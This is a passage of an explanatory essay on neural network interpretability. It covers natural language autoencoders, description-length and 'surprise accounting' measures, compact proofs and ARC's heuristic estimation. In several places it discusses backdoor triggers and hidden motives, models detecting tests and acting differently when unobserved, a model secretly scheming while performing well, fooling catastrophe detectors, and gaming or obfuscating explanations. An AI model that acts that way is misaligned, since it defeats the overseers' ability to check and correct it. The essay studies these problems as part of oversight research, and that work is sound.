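Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and don't argue for it, though they suggest an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand each other. But imitating a network is not enough for understanding it, since an exact copy would imitate the network perfectly without explaining it. The principle also doesn't specify which systems belong to the class. If the class contains only systems that people can understand, the principle is trivially true, so the class needs an independent definition,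 which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to future work.

Training gives a more concrete reason for optimism. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using people's instructions and judgements. Human categories are among the most useful patterns in that material, so even Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between human concepts and those that models use. They add that training rewards whatever helps a model predict text, and that some helpful intermediate steps may match nothing in human thought. Both points seem right. AlphaZero developed many familiar chess concepts without any human games to learn from, which suggests that the game itself makes some concepts useful to both people and programs.

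Research on whether different models converge draws on a similar idea. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Pierucci and colleagues attribute to Huh and colleagues, models move towards the same internal picture of reality as they become more capable, even if they learned from different kinds of data. If learning about the world leads all capable learners towards one picture, people may have moved towards it too.

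The evidence is mixed. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual measures of similarity for model size and found much weaker signs of overall convergence. The similarity that remained was in which items were close neighbours. Two models might both place "cat" near "dog", for example, but arrange animals, tools and emotions quite differently overall. This is still some reason to expect models and people to share concepts, since many everyday concepts group similar things together.

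But convergence between models can't show whether people share their concepts, because two networks could independently learn the same distinction even if people lack it. Lomasov and colleagues' study of a chess network also suggests that a program can move away from human concepts in the layers that matter most to how well it plays. Optimists need a measure of how much of a model's activity human language can capture.

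### Putting an activation into words and back

Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then rebuild it from that description, come closest to providing such a measure. Whatever is wrong in the rebuilt activation is something the description did not capture. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues applied the method to several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

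The method uses two models that start as copies of the one under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads those paragraphs, but not the activation, and produces a list of numbers.

A fresh copy writes nonsense when given an activation because it has never received one in this form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by asking another Claude model to read passages of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

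In the main stage of training there were no more example descriptions. The verbaliser wrote several accounts of each activation, and the training program reinforced those that let the reconstructor come closest to the original. At the same time, it adjusted the reconstructor to reduce its errors. A penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The measure of success was the share of variation explained:

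share = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, 3 and 4, and the mean activation is 0 and 0. The squared distance from the mean is 3² + 4² = 25. If the reconstructor produces 3 and 2, the squared error is 0² + 2² = 4, and the share for this activation is 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. A reconstructor that always produced the mean would score zero.

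The share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage, and it was 0.6 to 0.8 after the main stage. A few paragraphs of English can therefore capture most of the variation in these activations, which is encouraging for optimists.

The score would mean little if the two models had developed a private code, for example by using an odd word to stand for something unrelated to its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructor only slightly worse, so it seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

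The descriptions also have some connection with what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then often ended the next line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

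Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a more practical test. Researchers trained a hidden motive into a model, which made it do odd things such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an AI auditor had to discover the motive. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the autoencoders' descriptions, and in less than 3% with other tools. The descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These are familiar concepts that the model hadn't mentioned. Finding them is valuable, but it doesn't show that the method can find concepts that people lack.

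### Words that identify without describing

The descriptions also include made-up details. For the rhyme about the carrot, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean history, it named a source that was not in the passage. Readers can catch such errors by checking the original text, but they cannot check claims about the model's internal processing that way.

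Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even though this result suggests it should fall. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

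Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is unsurprising, because the training rewards a description for picking out the right activation, not for being true. Neighbours may still call a flat "the doctor's flat" years after the doctor has moved out, and a visitor who asks for it will find the right door. A false detail about Korean history can likewise point the reconstructor to the right region of activations.

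*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar, earlier system by Chalnev, whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that activations could be recovered from their descriptions, not that the descriptions were good, and simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A low reconstruction error is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears. Checking claims one at a time would be better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this, and also compares the usual reconstructor with an independent one that could not have learned the verbaliser's habits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026), who host public versions for open models, still call for reliable tests that are hard to game.

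The remaining error is just as hard to interpret. Concepts that people lack are only one possible explanation for the 20% to 40% of the variation that is missing from the rebuilt activations. The descriptions are limited to about 500 words and word pieces, so some information may not fit. Some of the missing variation may be noise. Some is missing because training stopped while the score was still rising, by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled. The percentage is also a poor guide to importance. In the experiments with the Jacobian lens, 6–7% of the variation had most of the influence on what a model reported.

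Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", and give the example of a model secretly trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it. Yet the trigger might be an ordinary phrase that anyone would understand. Information that a model can't put into words is therefore not always information that people can't understand, and the size of the error doesn't distinguish the two.

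The verbaliser learned its style from descriptions in ordinary English, and the penalty keeps it close to that style. If an activation contained a concept that people lack, the verbaliser would probably produce the nearest familiar words, and readers would have no sign that anything was missing.

The leftover error could still be a good place to search for concepts that people lack. A researcher could subtract the rebuilt activation from the original, look for recurring patterns in what is left, and test whether changing them alters the model's behaviour, as Pierucci and colleagues propose. If changing a pattern did alter behaviour, the researcher would then show people examples of it and see whether they learn to predict its effects, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves.

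## What a standard without human understanding would require

Researchers might one day find a pattern that changes a model's behaviour, show people hundreds of examples, and discover that nobody can learn to predict its effects. They would have no explanation by the human-centred standard. They might still have one by the model-centred standard, but they would need another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Matching the model's activations wouldn't be enough, because a complete record of the calculation does that too.

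Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's credit model relies on applicants' postcodes. The bank sends a file of several million numbers that supposedly explains how the model treats postcodes. Nobody can read the file, but the regulator's software can use it. The regulator should ask for at least five things before relying on the file.

### Five requirements

The bank has to state which behaviour the file explains, because a large network does so many things that an account of one may be useless for another. "The model treats postcodes appropriately" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "Among applications like last year's, changing only the postcode would change fewer than one decision in 10,000", which specifies the inputs, the outcome and a limit.

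The bank also has to state who will use the file and how much computing time they will need. Opacity is relative to an agent, whether a person or a program. Without a limit on computing time, the regulator's program would need no explanation, because it could run the credit model on every possible application and count the decisions that changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use zip files to show that explaining is more than compressing, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand the contents. A time limit also deals with this case, because if the bank sent a zipped copy of its model, the regulator's program would have to unpack it and run it as before, saving no time.

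The file must lead to correct predictions about applications that the bank didn't choose. Otherwise a list of last year's decisions would meet the standard. It must also lead to correct predictions about interventions, because programs P and Q give the same output for every pair of flats and differ only when an engineer changes something inside them. A regulator that orders a bank to remove part of a model needs to know what the model will do afterwards.

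The description should be shorter than both the model and a list of the outputs the description covers. This rules out an exact copy of the model, which would predict every output without explaining any of them. A short description has to rely on regularities in what the model does, and those regularities make it possible to predict new cases.

Finally, the regulator needs a check that doesn't depend on trusting the bank. People who read an explanation sometimes notice that it makes no sense, but they can't do this if the explanation is unreadable. CK couldn't tell whether what the credit firm told her was true, even though she could read it, and a regulator with an unreadable file would be in a worse position.

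### Measuring an explanation in bits

One way to reward short descriptions without rewarding vague ones is to count the errors as well:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the errors it leaves

Both lengths are in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The errors are the corrections needed to recover exactly what the model did. In statistics, the minimum description length principle is to choose the description with the smallest total length.

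Take program Q's choices for 1,000 pairs of flats. A plain list needs one bit per pair, or 1,000 bits. Suppose the explanation "it picks the larger flat" takes 10 bits in some agreed code and is right for 900 of the pairs. Correcting the other 100 takes about

1,000 × [0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1)] ≈ 469 bits

which makes 479 in total. The full rule, with its three weights, might take 30 bits. It leaves no errors, so it wins easily. But if the record covered only 10 pairs, the plain list would be the shortest description, at 10 bits. A rule is worth its length only when there is enough behaviour for it to explain.

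Program P makes the same choices, so it gets the same totals. The record has to include the results of interventions to distinguish the two programs. A description of P that mentions a total for each flat then needs extra bits to translate totals into the differences that P stores. Counting these bits also discourages the contrived translations that make causal abstraction too easy to satisfy.

A similar formula appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The centre is a research organisation that hopes to make powerful AI systems safe by explaining them mathematically. Surprise accounting, as the formula is called, measures how surprising a behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation, then adds the number of surprising facts in the explanation.

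The centre's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, even though it looks random. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
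| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps until someone also notices the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Together they show that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so the final OR gate always receives one TRUE.

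The description "it always outputs TRUE" is much shorter. It would win under the plain formula because it takes only a few bits, but it just restates what needed explaining. It gains nothing in surprise accounting, because anyone who checked it against the circuit would still find the same 256 results surprising. Brevity is therefore a good measure only if the explanation must also derive the behaviour from the model's parts.

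Surprise accounting also gives a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation, which is that the total surprise should roughly equal the number of bits of selection used to produce the behaviour. In this case the centre had made one half of the circuit at random and built the other half from it, so there was no further pattern to find. If a network has memorised some facts, the centre accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

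### Proofs that are shorter than checking everything

A mathematical proof about a model would meet the demand for an independent check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each one to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the nearly 17 million possible sequences.

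Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that the networks give far more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. They used this interpretation to write proofs. In each proof, a program computes a percentage from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that every network of this type is at least as accurate as the percentage the program computes for it. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

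| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks simpler sequences that settle the rest | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the full interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the longer combinations of those numbers. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

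The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and use worst-case bounds for whatever the approximations leave out. The refinement in the table separates a component's average effect from the small variations around it, so that only the variations need a worst-case bound. Gross and colleagues knew from their interpretation of the network that these variations were small, and using this fact doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

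If an interpretation is wrong, the guarantee it produces in this system will be weak but still true. Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. The strength of the guarantee can therefore measure an explanation's faithfulness without depending on anyone's opinion of it. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method for evaluating any mechanistic explanation, however researchers came up with it, and cite further work using it from 2024 and 2025.

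The main difficulty is that small errors add up. If an explanation of the flat program gets each attribute's contribution right to within 2 points, the errors would often cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for a total that is wrong by 6 points and a comparison between two flats that is wrong by 12. In a network, the errors from one step also feed into the next. When Gross and colleagues approximated three parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel out in a network, so a short proof can't show that they do.

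The Alignment Research Center supported this work but considers such guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. Even though the networks in this work had one layer and performed a task that can be solved in one line of code, the shortest useful proofs lost about 30 percentage points.

### Estimating what a model does without running it

The centre's alternative is to make a best estimate without a guarantee. For example, someone who knows of no pattern that would make zeros more or less common among the digits of π can estimate, without a proof, that a tenth of them are zeros. A *heuristic explanation* of a network similarly treats the network's parts as unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relation, and the estimate changes when someone points out another. For the networks that find the largest number, the centre's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy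 than the proofs' guarantees were.

The Alignment Research Center mainly wants such estimates for rare and dangerous failures. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that if a model misbehaves with probability p, testers may need about 1/p random inputs to measure p. The centre's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to measure this without knowing the structure, but if they knew it, they could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million.

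The centre doesn't expect people to understand the structure of real networks. It imagines explanations in a formal language that "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net", for an algorithm to use. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every network there is an explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well as random testing in the same computing time:

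(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the outputs

Averaging the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an error of roughly ε, so the algorithm is allowed about as much time as that many runs of the network take. If ε is 0.01, that is 10,000 runs. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's weights, so it does not have to be short, but the time limit still rules out running the network on every possible input.

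The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that the centre has no clear definition of the term. Suppose an algorithm estimates that a network's average output is 0, because it has found nothing in the network's structure to suggest otherwise. It then runs 100 of about a million possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A pollster would now estimate an average close to 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would estimate about 0.0001, since it counts only the inputs it has checked. The lower estimate seems odd, but it allows for the possibility that a model detects testing and behaves differently the rest of the time. If the network does output 1 for every input, the centre thinks a short explanation exists, and the algorithm must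 receive that explanation before it may estimate 1.

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a known distribution of inputs but doesn't run any inputs through the network. It uses the weights to calculate the average activation of each unit in the first layer and how the activations vary together, then repeats this layer by layer to the output. For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than random sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times more efficient, and with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

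The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computing as it would take to draw 5,695 random samples, which would usually have included no cases of the event.

However, a random network has no learned behaviour to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes attempts to explain tiny networks trained to find the second-largest number in a sequence. The centre fully explained one with 10 weights that makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation came to about 40 bits, which is plausibly the amount of selection that training applied. The researchers understood the network well enough to write a version by hand that makes no mistakes. They more or less explained another with 32 weights. In a network with 432 weights, they worked out what several units compute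 but couldn't turn this into an estimate as good as random sampling, and large language models have billions of weights or more.

Paul Christiano, the centre's executive director, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as two bets. The first is that everything computers do has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance that the centre will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He points out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can yet predict that rate from how the model works.

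### AI systems as the audience

An algorithm that turns an explanation into a single estimate makes very limited use of it. A more capable user is an AI system that can write programs, generate its own questions and use the explanation in ways nobody planned.

Some AI systems already work directly with the weights of small networks. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 210 kinds of task. In one, it had to find the largest output a network could produce and an input that produced it. In another, it had to decide whether two networks agree on every input in some range, and support the answer with a counterexample or a certificate that a program could check. It could write analysis programs, but could run a network at most 50 times and couldn't train anything.

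Astra passed 83% of 1,461 tests. It passed all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 514 of the 742 that depended on real data it hadn't seen, such as photographs. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed, Astra relied on false assumptions it hadn't checked, for example by treating a network as a simple weighted sum. Many of its successful methods used mathematics that a person could follow and verify.

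These results give another reason to say who an explanation is for. A list of weights that means nothing to an engineer may be fairly clear to Astra if the network is small. The results also show that an AI user can misjudge a network as confidently as a person can, so its opinion of an explanation is not a sufficient check. The AI must also answer questions whose answers someone can verify.

The benchmark suggests how to test whether one AI system can explain a network to another, though it doesn't include such a test. Two copies of an AI system could receive the network's weights, the same questions and the same computing budget, but only one would receive the explanation. If that copy answered more questions correctly, the explanation would have helped. Schut and colleagues ran similar tests on an earlier version of AlphaZero, as did Anthropic on its AI auditor. People also wanted to understand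 the result in both cases, but the tests would have worked just as well if they hadn't.

The model that uses an explanation should preferably come from a different developer than the model that produces it, because two models trained together may share a private code. An explanation that helps only a model trained with the explainer would be hard for anyone else to check.

### Verification without insight

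Even if an explanation met all five requirements, a critic could say that it only verifies what a model does. In mathematics, verification is possible without understanding, because a computer proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof follows from fixed rules even when no mathematician understands the proof. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

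The objection is right about proofs that check every input. Running a network on all 17 million sequences establishes its accuracy exactly but doesn't explain why the accuracy is so high. But such a proof fails the requirement of brevity. Gross and colleagues measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the quantities it would have to take from observation. The count was about a billion for the proof that checks every sequence, 16,000 for the one that checks simpler sequences, and 8,000 for the one that uses the full interpretation. Shorter proofs generally required more knowledge of how the networks work.

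Whether a short but unreadable proof counts as an explanation depends partly on how the word "explanation" is defined. If understanding is an ability or a kind of compression, a program that uses the proof to predict new cases may count as understanding. Even people who work on such methods differ on whether to call them interpretability. The summary of a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, while the Alignment Research Center says that "interpretability" is perhaps not the right word for its approach.

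The regulator doesn't have to settle this question, because it mostly needs to know what the credit model will do. Mathematicians would lose more without understanding, because they use the ideas in one proof to find the next. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her would also learn little from an unreadable file, even if it were correct.

### People still choose the questions

People also have to decide what the explanation should cover. "Changing only the postcode" is fairly easy to define for a program, but a catastrophe is much harder to define. The Alignment Research Center suggests using existing language models to build a detector for catastrophic outputs, but admits that a smarter model could find ways to fool it.

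*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, an essay by a former researcher at the centre, raises a related problem. A model that secretly schemes against its developers may perform its tasks as well as an honest one, so an explanation of its good performance could leave out the scheming. The explanation would have to cover scheming without using up its limited length on thousands of other things that don't affect performance, and the essay offers no way to ensure this. A researcher who later returned to the centre replied in 2026 that the centre now had much clearer answers to most of these questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

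Readable explanations have this problem too, because their readers also have to know what to ask. With a formally stated question, other people can at least see exactly what the explanation leaves out. If the bank's file covers only postcodes, a consumer group can point out that surnames may reveal much the same information.

People must also trust whatever checks the explanation. With compact proofs, a mathematician can examine the argument once for all networks of a given type, and after that people only need to trust a computer to do arithmetic. Computers round their numbers, though, and Gross and colleagues had to deal with the rounding separately. Heuristic estimates require more trust, because no proof shows that they are accurate. Users can check estimates for common events against random tests, but they can't do this for events too rare to appear in any test.

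Human understanding therefore still has a role, but people need to understand the method. The Alignment Research Center seems to agree. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest, launched in 2026, to improve on the centre's estimates for random networks. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, some of the prizes go to the method that most improves "our understanding", and the centre is less interested in opaque code that a language model has optimised. This is a real concession to the human-centred standard, but a modest one, because a few specialists can study one method for years, whereas nobody could study the explanation of every new model that way.

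### Cheating on the test

An explainer could do well on any of these measures without explaining anything. The simplest way to game the matching sampling principle is to write the answer into the explanation, so that the algorithm only has to copy it. The Alignment Research Center prevents this by adding a second input that selects one of a huge number of related questions. The algorithm has to do well on average over questions drawn at random, and the explanation is too short to list all the answers. The regulator could do the same by asking about randomly chosen towns, income groups and loan types after the bank has submitted its file.

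Description length has a similar weakness, because it depends on the code. The bank could invent a code in which its whole explanation is a single symbol. To prevent this, the regulator has to fix the code in advance or count the code's definitions toward the length of the explanation.

It is harder to guard against a developer who tampers with the model itself. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code except which outputs go with which inputs. If a developer scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would not reveal how it works. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch networks during training and record each structure as it forms. It has not yet fully worked out even one non-trivial example of describing such structure and using it in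 an estimate. If the plan is right, a regulator that doesn't trust a bank would need access to the training of the bank's credit model as well as to the finished weights.
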